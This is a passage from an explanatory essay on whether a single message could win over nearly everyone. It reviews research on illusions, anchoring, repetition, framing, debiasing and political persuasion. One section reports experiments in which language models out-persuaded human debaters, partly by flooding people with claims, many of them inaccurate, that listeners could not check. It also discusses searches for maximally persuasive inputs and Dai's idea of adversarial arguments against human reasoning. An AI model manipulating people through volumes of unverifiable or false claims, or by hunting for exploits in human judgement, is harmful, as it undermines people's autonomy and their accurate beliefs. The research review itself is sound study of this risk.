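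A photo of a striped dress spread across the internet in February 2015 because people disagreed about its colours. Some saw blue and black, while others, often looking at the same screen, saw white and gold. The dress was blue and black, but many people who saw white and gold continued to see those colours after they were told.

The leading explanation concerns the light in which viewers take the dress to be standing. The light that reaches a camera from a piece of cloth depends on both the cloth and the lamp or sky that illuminates it. For any one colour of light,

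light reaching the camera = illumination × share of it that the cloth reflects

The photograph records only the product of the illumination and the cloth's reflectance, and the visual system has to estimate each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pale stripe in the photograph contains 1.2 times as much blue light as yellow. If the dress is in bluish shade, where the illumination has the same ratio of blue to yellow, the cloth must reflect both equally, so it is white. If the illumination is yellowish, with a ratio of 0.8, the cloth must reflect 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 times as much blue as yellow, so it is blue. Similarly, the dark stripes can be gold cloth in shade or slightly shiny black cloth under a strong yellow lamp.

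Most photographs contain enough clues to establish what the light was like. This one contains few, so the answer depends on what a viewer's visual system assumes, much as the two Bayesians drew different conclusions from the same five balls. Both camps seem to work out colours by the same procedure, but because that procedure relies on these assumptions, they see different colours in the photograph, and neither colour scheme could convince nearly everyone who looked at it.

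## When a known bias still changes what people believe

Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines still sees one as longer but believes they are equal, and would rely on the ruler when cutting a plank to match either line. Everyone could have a weakness like this without it misleading their decisions, whereas capture requires a lasting change in what people believe.

### Modules and central reasoning

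Fodor's theory explains how people can see the illusion without believing it. He contrasted modules with central systems, which form beliefs and, unlike modules, can draw on anything the person knows. When people decide whether the lines are equal, they can consider how the lines look, what the ruler showed, what they once read about illusions, and whether they trust the friend who lent them the ruler.

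Fodor took scientific reasoning as his model. Evidence for or against a scientific theory can come from any field, as when physicists' estimates of the Earth's age bore on Darwin's theory of evolution. How well the evidence supports a theory also depends on how the theory fits with everything else scientists believe.

If Fodor is right, an input can exploit how people form beliefs only by bypassing central reasoning or by supplying reasons that people consider and wrongly find convincing. It can bypass central reasoning by influencing an answer before people have applied what they know, or on a subject they know nothing about.

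A mind that can use any piece of knowledge may still fail to find the right piece in time. Fodor also doubted that psychologists would ever explain central reasoning well, because a process that can draw on everything is hard to study. If he was right, a persuader would struggle to find its weaknesses, but nobody else could easily show that it has none. Tooby and Cosmides, among others, think that specialised mechanisms do much of our reasoning too. If so, some illusions of judgement may be as hard to dispel as visual illusions.

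### An arbitrary number

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number the person happens to have in mind. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) tested whether a warning prevents it. They gave University of Virginia students supposedly random identification numbers, all close to 1,930. The students said whether their number was higher or lower than the number of physicians in the local phone book, and then estimated how many physicians it listed. The 408 students in this experiment had said they knew little about the subject.

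Students who received no number guessed 219 on average. Before the comparison, the researchers warned three groups that having a large number in mind raises people's estimates, and asked them not to let this happen. These groups still averaged 487, 501 and 539. Another group read the warning only after giving estimates that averaged 745. They then lowered their answers, but not by enough to remove the effect.

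The 745 shows roughly how the anchor affected people who had no warning. It was 526 above the control group's average, while the averages of the three warned groups were still 268 to 320 above it. By this comparison, the warning removed about 40 to 50 per cent of the effect. This may overstate the warning's effect, since a few very high guesses can distort such averages, and the final answers of the anchored groups did not differ reliably from one another.

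Wilson and colleagues think that people can remove a bias only if they know they have it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and can control their answers. The warning gave students the direction but not the size. People can measure the error in the Müller-Lyer illusion with a ruler, but the students had nothing to measure their estimates against. Some students heard, wrongly, that a large number would *lower* their estimates, and their estimates averaged 641. The students seem to have adjusted their estimates in whatever direction the warning implied.

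In a smaller experiment, offering dinner for two as a prize for the most accurate answer did not noticeably weaken the anchor's effect either.

Knowledge of the subject did help in the first experiment, in which 116 students estimated the number of countries in the United Nations (then 159) after some of them had drawn the number 1,930 from a bag. Drawing 1,930 influenced the students who knew little about the question but not those who knew more. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, argue that warnings can also help when people supply the anchor themselves. For example, someone estimating the freezing point of vodka may start from that of water and adjust downwards. A warning made people adjust further, though that experiment had only 48 participants.

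An arbitrary number that shifts people's estimates is close to a pure exploit, because it has no bearing on the answer and a different number would have led to different estimates. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, people gave higher estimates after a wheel of fortune landed on a higher number. But this kind of anchor can only shift a quantity that people are unsure about, so it could not convert them to an idea by itself.

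### Seeing bias in other people

In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross coined the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to notice biases more readily in others than in themselves. The Virginia students had already shown something similar. In the experiment on warnings, they rated the anchor's influence on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 meant no effect, and the average rating was 5.23 for themselves and 5.53 for other people.

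The gap is small, but the students were also wrong about themselves. Those who reported no effect on their own answers still estimated 365 physicians on average, two-thirds more than the control group's 219. The different warnings changed students' views of other people's susceptibility but not of their own. Every school could therefore teach a population about one of its weaknesses while most people still believed it applied only to others.

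### Statements that people have heard before

People tend to judge a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to read and understand, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Psychologists long assumed that knowledge would prevent the mistake, so that no amount of repetition would persuade people that the Atlantic is the largest ocean.

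Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repeating a statement made it seem truer even when participants knew about its subject. They also compared two models of how people reach a judgement. In one, people consult their knowledge only if they have not already judged the statement by how easy it is to read. In the other, they consult their knowledge first.

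Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that ease leads the person to answer "true" when it has the chance, and G the probability of guessing "true" when nothing else decides. For a false statement, the probability of answering "true" is

ease first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has a 0.8 chance of knowing that a claim is false (K) and a 0.5 chance of guessing "true" if they have to guess (G). Repetition raises the chance that they accept the claim because it feels easy to process (F) from 0.2 to 0.3. If people rely on ease before checking their knowledge, repetition increases the probability of accepting the falsehood from 28 to 37 per cent. If they check their knowledge first, the increase is only from 12 to 13 per cent. Fazio's team found that the ease-first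 model fitted their results better, which suggests that education would protect people less against repeated falsehoods than it would if they checked their knowledge first.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges this conclusion. It refines both models and finds that they fit seven earlier datasets about equally well. In a new experiment, 198 people rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged 120 statements, half of them repeated, as true or false. The repetition effect (the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual people's changes) was 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for falsehoods that almost anyone would recognise.

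If the individual changes follow a bell curve, repetition made about 57 per cent of people more likely to accept the obvious falsehoods, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. These results fitted the knowledge-first model much better. But in a second experiment, with 126 students in Germany, knowledge gave less protection. Before judging a claim such as "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", some students read a hint that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. The hints made their answers far more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition.

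Repetition therefore isn't quite a pure exploit when people know something about the subject, because it increases belief in true statements more than in false ones. It comes closer when they know nothing. Strong prior opinions may not prevent this effect. PsyPost's *Repetition boosts belief in false climate claims even for climate science advocates* describes two experiments, with 52 and 120 people, in which repetition made climate-sceptical claims seem truer even to supporters of climate science.

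### How large the repetition effect is

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. With an effect of that size, repetition would move a statement of average credibility to about the 64th percentile. Earlier studies had found the effect in people from 5 to 80 years old, and even in people paid to be accurate.

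The size of the effect varies considerably between experiments. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, as implied by the variation that Ye and colleagues report within and between studies. If these effects follow a bell curve around 0.37, repetition would do nothing or backfire in about a fifth of cases. Almost all the research came from Europe and North America, with one article from Asia and one from South America, so it cannot show that the effect is common to all humans.

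The best protection seems to be checking a claim when people first encounter it. Ye and colleagues found that the task people performed at that stage, and clear signs that a statement was true or false, affected how much repetition influenced them later. In one earlier experiment, labelling headlines "false" removed the effect, while labelling them "disputed" did little. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found no repetition effect when people concentrated on accuracy, whether the setting had much advertising or little. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, found that warnings make people more sceptical as they take in a statement and weaken the effect of repetition.

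Believing repeated statements may even be sensible. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that it improves accuracy when a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. Suppose a source is right 80 per cent of the time and someone starts out with no opinion. One report should raise their confidence to 80 per cent. A second report, if its errors are independent of the first's, should raise it to

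0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%

If the second report copies the first, confidence should stay at 80 per cent. People who cannot tell copies from fresh reports will become too confident, and an advertiser can produce copies very cheaply. A dishonest persuader may therefore exploit a habit that serves people well among honest neighbours.

### How much training removes

If warnings and knowledge remove only part of a bias, practice might remove more. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) compared an instructional game with a video. Both explained the biases, but the game also let players practise and gave them personal feedback on their mistakes. One experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character while overlooking their circumstances).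 Another covered anchoring, as well as the tendencies to assume that other people are like oneself and to judge probabilities by resemblance.

City, University of London's *Video games improve decision making* gives the average reductions in each experiment. Subtracting them from 100 gives the share of the bias that was left:

| | Immediately afterwards | At least two months later |
|---|---|---|
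| First experiment, game | 54% | 65% |
| First experiment, video | 81% | 80% |
| Second experiment, game | 68% | 76% |
| Second experiment, video | 75% | 81% |

These are good results for one session, and the improvement extended to kinds of problem the training had not covered. But after two months, two-thirds to three-quarters of the bias remained even with the better method. More sessions might remove more. If each one removed a quarter of what remained, ten would leave about 6 per cent, but the biases might equally level off well above zero, as the Müller-Lyer illusion did with practice.

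Sceptics have suspected that such training works only when something reminds people to apply it. Sellier and colleagues (2019) therefore trained business students in one of the games, some before and some after an unannounced case exercise in one of their courses. The students didn't know that the game and the exercise were connected. Those who had already trained were more likely to choose the best solution to the case, according to PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*. This suggests that the lessons carry over to real decisions, although it is only one field experiment.

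### Persuasive but wrong arguments

Anchoring and repetition mostly bypass central reasoning. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, thinks some inputs would work through it. In his 2018 post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, he compared people to machine-learning systems, which often fail on adversarial examples and on inputs unlike their training data. He saw no reason to expect human values to be free of such problems. In the comments, he added that explicit reasoning probably has its own adversarial examples, namely "arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong".

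An AI safety researcher replied that the analogy was weaker than it seemed. People can reason explicitly and have some idea of what they do and don't know, so they should be able to notice when they face something strange. He expected quick, intuitive value judgements to go badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions, but was much less sure that careful reasoning about probabilities would.

Dai agreed that people have a safety mechanism. Intuition and deliberate reasoning can check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can err in the same direction, as often happens when people want something to be true, or people can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai thought the mechanism might often stop humans from exploiting each other but fail against something that searched harder for weaknesses. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible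 cases where even human persuaders had succeeded.

The critic accepted much of this but pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those humans evolved in. Image classifiers, by contrast, can fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they learned from.

This point is strong for unfamiliar situations but weaker for deliberate attacks. An image classifier may be right about nearly every ordinary photograph and still fail on one that someone altered to deceive it. Similarly, a long record of good reasoning about problems that nobody designed to mislead doesn't show how people would cope with arguments selected for their power to mislead. Human reasoning has also done best where experiments could expose mistakes, and arguments about what people ought to value are much harder to test.

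Another participant asked what the analogy added to the familiar fact that people sometimes behave badly. Dai answered that it had changed his estimate of how common these failures are. He used to think they were rare, like bugs in software, but now suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations. That would make dangerous inputs much easier to find, but he inferred this from machines, without any measurement of people.

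A third participant asked how a person's values could be mistaken, since the person judges everything else by them. Dai conceded that he had no formal answer. His intuition was that values make sense only within a limited range of possibilities and become more or less random beyond it, and that nobody should treat a random response as what the person really wants. The disagreement matters for capture because, if values cannot be mistaken, persuasion could not give a population the wrong ones.

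### The case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. In *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, published in Reason, he cites the supposed brainwashing of American prisoners in the Korean War as a failure. Of about 4,400 captured soldiers, 23 (half a per cent) chose to go to China after the war. Even they were probably not real converts, since they had collaborated with their captors and feared punishment at home. A court there sentenced one returning prisoner to ten years in jail, and prosecutors sought the death penalty for another.

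Nobody actually flashed "drink Coke" on a cinema screen in the experiment that made subliminal advertising famous, and later experiments have not found that such messages meaningfully influence behaviour.

Mercier also reinterprets experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, which seemed to show that people automatically believe whatever they are told and need effort to disbelieve it. Participants read supposed facts about words in the Hopi language, such as "a ghoren is a jug", and learned a moment later whether each was true. When the researchers distracted them at that moment, they tended to remember statements as true even if they had been told they were false. But Mercier's reading is that participants had little reason to care what a ghoren isn't. When a statement conflicts with what people know, such as "soft soap is edible", their first reaction is to reject it. When learning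 that a statement is false would be informative, as with "John is a liberal", they start from doubt.

Mercier's explanation is evolutionary. Koalas eat only eucalyptus leaves, so they hardly need to worry about poison, whereas rats and humans will try almost anything and have had to become careful eaters. He thinks humans likewise became more careful about what to believe as they became able to communicate about more things. When exhaustion or distraction disables their more sophisticated faculties, he expects them to fall back on stubbornness, not gullibility.

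This is good evidence against exploits that rely on wearing people down or slipping a message past their attention. Repetition has only small effects on belief in obvious falsehoods, which is consistent with this. But the evidence is weaker against ideas that work through reasoning, and Mercier agrees that misconceptions spread when people find them intuitively appealing. Vaccination seems wrong to many people because it means putting something from a disease into a healthy body. A false idea that fits an intuition most humans share could have the same advantage everywhere.

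Mercier replies that such beliefs usually have little effect on what people do. Most people who accused Hillary Clinton's aides of running a paedophile ring from a pizza restaurant did no more than leave the restaurant one-star reviews. When a belief accompanies action that involves risk or sacrifice, he thinks the wish to act usually comes first. For example, people who already want to attack a minority look for rumours that would justify it.

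If he is right, a false idea could spread very widely without controlling collective decisions, so it would not amount to capture. But voting and supporting a policy require very little of most people, so a belief that rarely changes anyone's private life could still influence an election. Rumours that justify an attack may also lead people to join it who would otherwise have stayed at home.

### Beliefs that discredit their critics

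Mercier's evidence is mainly about how hard it is to give people new beliefs. The same resistance would protect a bad idea once people had accepted it, since they would judge criticism by how well it fitted the idea. Some beliefs could strengthen this protection by including an explanation of why people criticise them.

Bayes's rule shows how this could work. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident in a doctrine, which means odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. They think that experts would criticise it with probability 0.2 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. When the experts do criticise it, the odds become

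4 × 0.2/0.8 = 1

so confidence falls to 50 per cent. Now suppose that the doctrine also says that the experts belong to a conspiracy against it. The believer then expects criticism with probability 0.9 if the doctrine is true, and the odds become

4 × 0.9/0.8 = 4.5

The critics slightly raise the believer's confidence, to about 82 per cent. Better arguments won't help if the believer has already discounted anything the experts might say.

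Anyone who protects a doctrine this way and obeys the laws of probability must lose confidence in it if the experts stay silent. The odds would become 4 × 0.1/0.2, or 2 to 1, and confidence would fall to 67 per cent. A consistent reasoner cannot treat both criticism and silence as support. The conspiracy believers Fost described do treat both as support, so a rule against this would expose their mistake. The doctrine also becomes harder to accept in the first place, because "the doctrine is true and the experts are conspiring against it" cannot be more probable than "the doctrine is true".

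Discrediting critics is sometimes justified. Doctors ignore people who sell miracle cures because they have independent evidence that the cures don't work. Discrediting critics is dangerous when the only reason to distrust them is that they disagree, because then nobody can criticise the belief and still be trusted.

A belief could also stop criticism from reaching people at all. Dai worried that people who are sure their values need no further improvement could tell an AI to block any message that might change their minds. People who thought they still had something to learn could not protect themselves so completely without also blocking arguments they needed to hear, so the more dogmatic group would be better defended in a contest between the two.

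The idea that beliefs survive because they disable criticism is better supported by logic than by evidence. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues, describes the most famous case, a small American group that expected a great flood in December 1954. The book reports that when no flood came, committed members explained the failure away and began looking for converts. But Thomas Kelly, who studied newly opened archives, argued in 2025 that the group soon broke up and that its leader recanted.

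Religions are better evidence that mistaken beliefs can last, though none has ever persuaded nearly everyone. Several have survived for more than a thousand years while contradicting one another on central points, so at least some of their doctrines must be false. It is harder to say why those doctrines lasted, because parents, schools and laws also helped pass them on.

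## How many people a single message has moved

Religions have had centuries to win people over, whereas persuasion experiments measure the effect of a single message or conversation, usually as an average. That average isn't enough to work out θ, the share of people who adopt the belief.

### One average, many possibilities

Suppose a message raises average agreement with a proposal by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone may have moved up by 10 points, or one person in ten may have moved from 0 to 100 while the rest did not move. The message may also have moved 60 per cent of people up by 30 points and the other 40 per cent down by 20. Since nobody can move more than 100 points, we can be sure only that at least 10 per cent of people moved towards the message.

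θ also depends on where people start, so the same average shift can give different values. If everyone moves from 20 to 30, they all still oppose the proposal and θ is zero. If everyone moves from 45 to 55, they have all changed sides and θ is one.

Experiments can't easily fill this gap, because researchers never observe the same person both with and without the message. Asking people for their opinion before and after the message helps, but their answers would vary a little without it. A control group, which doesn't receive the message, shows only how much answers vary on average.

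### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

A famous experiment on choice shows how much an average can conceal. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 per cent chose to save 200 people for certain.

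Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

The wording changed the popularity of the certain option by 50 percentage points, but each student saw only one version. To find out how many would switch, we need to know how many would choose the certain option in both. Call this share c. The students who would switch as predicted, from the certain option to the gamble, are the rest of the 72 per cent:

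share who switch = 0.72 − c

Since only 22 per cent chose the certain option when they read about deaths, c cannot be more than 0.22. It could also be zero. The share who would switch is therefore between 50 and 72 per cent. The two extremes look like this:

| Choice when reading about lives saved, then about deaths | Fewest switch as predicted | Most switch as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Certain option, then gamble | 50% | 72% |
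| Certain option both times | 22% | 0% |
| Gamble both times | 28% | 6% |
| Gamble, then certain option | 0% | 22% |

The possibilities range from half the students ignoring the wording to more of them reacting to it, but 22 per cent in the opposite direction. Across this range, at least 28 per cent do not do what the bias predicts. The groups are small, so sampling error could shift these limits by several points.

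Statisticians call such limits Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. If *a* is the share who choose the certain option in the first version and *b* the share who do so in the second, the share who switch from it lies between max(*a* − *b*, 0) and min(*a*, 1 − *b*). *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that random assignment cannot narrow these bounds, because it gives no information about how the same person's two answers are related. The true share reaches either bound only in extreme cases. People who like certainty in one version probably tend to like it in the other, so the figure for these students would be nearer to 50 per cent than to 72.

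In later samples, the wording moved a smaller share of people. In the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset*, which covers 42 countries, 66 per cent of participants chose the certain option when they read about lives saved and 37 per cent when they read about deaths, so between 30 and 63 per cent would switch as predicted. *Online panels in social science research* reports 74 and 41 per cent among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. About a quarter of those workers said they had seen the problem before, but this made no detectable difference to the effect.

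The wording works like an exploit because an official could use it to win support for either programme. But it falls far short of moving nearly everyone, and Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the pattern of preferences behind it was not universal.

Another problem in the same paper did produce unanimity. The researchers asked 150 students to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The same students made both choices, so the share who chose each pair is known exactly and needs no bounds. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73 per cent. That pair gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750,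 which is $10 better either way, but only 3 per cent chose it.

When the researchers added up the amounts and showed the two totals to another 86 people, all 86 chose the better one. Presenting the choices separately had misled about three-quarters of the students. As with the pebble proof, everyone agreed because they could see that the answer was right.

### Small steps in the same direction

We can rarely verify how many people a political message has moved. The political scientist Alexander Coppock has studied how people respond to such messages in many randomised experiments. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), he concludes that supporters of opposing parties change their views in the same direction and by roughly the same amount when they receive the same information.

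Coppock and two colleagues tested a newspaper article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator then running for president, argued for replacing the American tax code with a flat tax of 14.5 per cent. They recruited about 1,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk and a group of policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists, and gave the article to some people in each sample. Everyone then rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among people who weren't given the article, Republicans on Mechanical Turk rated it more than a point higher than Democrats did, and the gap among professionals was about two and a half points. The article raised both parties' ratings by between half a point and a point in both samples.

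In a draft of the book, Coppock (2019) puts the usual effect of an article, advertisement or summary of research at about 5 percentage points. After ten days, a third to a half of the effect remains. The strong form of his thesis is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. He concedes that this is false, since an effect may be 3 points for Democrats and 5 for Republicans. The weak form is that information does not push some people the opposite way. He found no case of this opposite reaction in his own experiments, although other researchers have reported some.

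These results support the idea that people share a mechanism for responding to information. If Democrats and Republicans handled arguments in fundamentally different ways, an article by a Republican senator might well have driven them apart. The results are weaker evidence about humanity as a whole, because the people in the tax experiment were all Americans and might have learned the same habits. They are also group averages, so a 5-point rise in each party could mean that all its members moved a little or that one in twenty moved the full length of the scale.

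Such small effects are evidence against the idea that ordinary messages can win over nearly everyone. A message that turned 99 per cent of firm opponents into supporters would produce an average effect far above 5 points. As Coppock notes, if effects that large were common, people would constantly change their minds to match the last advertisement they saw. But these results come from ordinary articles and advertisements, so they can't rule out that an extraordinary message could have such an effect.

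When persuasion moves everyone by the same amount, the distance between them stays the same. The political scientist Diana Mutz therefore asked in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) how such persuasion could ever lead to consensus. People could at least reach the same verdict if the effects lasted and accumulated. Two people who start at 20 and 60 would reach 55 and 95 after seven shifts of 5 points, and both would then support the proposal.

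Other critics in the same discussion doubted that the experiments resemble politics. John Sides pointed out that participants have to read the messages, whereas outside the laboratory public opinion often diverges along party lines. He and Eunji Kim thought most political messages also signal which party supports what, a cue Coppock deliberately set aside. Andrew Little saw no contradiction between the experiments and this divergence, since each party's supporters may be seeing different information. Jamie Druckman asked what targeted messages or larger doses would do.

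### Nine minutes with a chatbot

An AI system can expose someone to more persuasion by answering objections for as long as the person will talk. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 language models. The positions covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

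The average effect was 9.4 points relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive options they tested would achieve 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Conversations with two of the models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies. Telling them to use facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than that simple instruction. Giving a model information about the person added only 0.4 points on average, even when this included the person's own explanation of their view.

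The models did nearly as well without knowing whom they were talking to, which suggests that a persuader may not need a different input for each person. This fits Coppock's picture of different people responding in similar ways. Knowing people more intimately than a survey allows might still help.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

The 2026 paper *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides a human comparison for judging an average of 9 or 10 points. Randomly chosen laypeople could win £10, while the other persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the ten policy issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

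| Persuader | Average effect in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best laypeople from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, in the first two of four studies | 13.9 |

The coaching tool let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual persuader in the first two studies had an estimated effect of 9.9 points.

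The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write at about a debater's length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

This is fairly good evidence that the AI had not discovered a hidden weakness in the human mind that human persuaders had missed. Such a weakness could presumably still be exploited in 54 words. Adding more claims also seems to have diminishing returns, because the persuasive effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 was associated with about 4 more points. If that pattern held, the next 4 points would take about 114 claims, and the 4 after that would take about 350, which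 is more than most people would read.

The paper also reports a figure that is closer to θ than any average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group. Some of these people may have moved only from just below the midpoint to just above it, and a few might have moved without any persuasion. Even so, converting almost half of one's opponents in about 15 minutes is remarkable, though slightly more than half remained unconverted.

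In the experiment on charity, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7. But the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Donors who talked with the AI also gave about 13 pence more than donors who talked with the canvassers.

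### Claims that participants could not check

Persuading people with many facts could also inform them, if the facts are true. In the 2025 experiments, an AI model rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate, and the researchers validated its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. About 30 per cent of the claims made by the most persuasive combinations were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

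Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether falsehoods persuade better than truths by telling one model to use invented information. The model became no more persuasive, which favours the other explanation, that models that make more claims simply make more mistakes. The test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Participants in the 2026 experiments seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion.

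If false claims change opinions as much as true ones, a flood of claims comes close to being a shared exploit. It doesn't bypass reasoning, since people may be drawing sensible conclusions from claims they can't quickly check. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of true and false claims each participant heard.

### Ten months later

In the 2025 study, about 40 per cent of the effect remained a month after the conversations. Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* were contacted again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the three studies of political opinions answered, most of them about ten months after their conversation.

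Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after it. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave this time.

The AI's remaining 1.9 points are about 14 per cent of the original effect. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60 per cent each month, only about 0.01 per cent of it would have been left after ten months. Comparing two studies that used different AI models is risky, and the true remaining effect could be as low as 0.4 points. Still, it looks as though most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts. Capture would require a much larger part to last, or a persuader who kept coming back.

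### Beyond a single conversation

No experiment seems to have measured what a persuader who kept coming back for years could do. If each monthly conversation added 13 points, 40 per cent of every earlier effect survived each month, and the effects simply added up, the total would level off at about 22 points:

13 + 13 × 0.4 + 13 × 0.4² + … = 13 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 22

But the effects might not add up so simply. People could tire of the arguments, or they could join groups and make commitments that helped their new opinions last. Political rivals would also argue back. The usual experiment leaves out all of this, and it pays people to stay in conversations that many would otherwise avoid. If an AI could convert 48 per cent of the opponents it talked to, but only 5 per cent of opponents agreed to talk, it would convert 2.4 per cent of all opponents.

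Researchers have also done little to search for the most persuasive possible input. In the most systematic attempt in the 2025 study, they trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models and less for the leading commercial ones.

A bigger search might find something better, but perhaps not much better if it only considered more replies of the same kind. If the quality of replies follows a bell curve, the best of a million is about three times as far above average as the best of 12. A gain of 2.3 points would then become about 7, even if the model could still recognise the best reply. But the bell curve is an assumption, and it leaves out inputs like an epistemic black hole. Nobody has run a search against a whole population that learns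 from millions of failures and tries inputs unlike ordinary arguments.

These conversations were mostly about British policy, on which many people have no strong commitment. Other researchers have used AI to change some moral opinions and beliefs about conspiracies, but these are much smaller changes than giving up a religion, abandoning one's children or accepting a new account of what makes life worth living. Commitments like these may be much harder to change. But arguments about values are hard to test, so people may have less protection against a bad one once they take it seriously.

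### Four seconds of flashing light

All these messages worked at least partly through what people understood. An episode of the cartoon *Pokémon*, broadcast in Japan on 16 December 1997, caused seizures in some viewers without their needing to understand anything. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* attributes the seizures to an image that flashed red and cyan twelve times a second for four seconds. Hundreds of viewers went to hospital, and *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* puts the number of children who had seizures at 685.

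Sheets's *How Pokémon sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital in 1997* puts the audience at about 4.6 million households. The 685 would be about one in 6,700 viewers if each household had only one, or one in 13,400 if each had two. The A.V. Club's *Pokémon shock* puts the audience at more than four million people, which would make the proportion at most about one in 5,800. On any of these estimates, more than 99.98 per cent of viewers did not have a seizure.

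For those who did have a seizure, the effect was drastic, and no argument or warning about bias would have stopped it once they were watching. The effect depended on a rare vulnerability. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* cites an estimate that one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, although between 0.3 and 8 per cent of people may show an unusual brain response to flashing light. Many victims could not have known they were at risk, since 76 per cent of the cases were first seizures.

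The broadcast is weak evidence of how far a deliberate attack on people's opinions could reach, because it caused seizures rather than changes in belief, and nobody designed the flashes to cause them. It does show that bypassing reasoning is not enough to make an input work on nearly everyone, since the flashes harmed only a few hundred viewers out of millions. Japan quickly developed broadcasting guidelines to reduce the risk of another incident.

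## How shared weaknesses add up across a population

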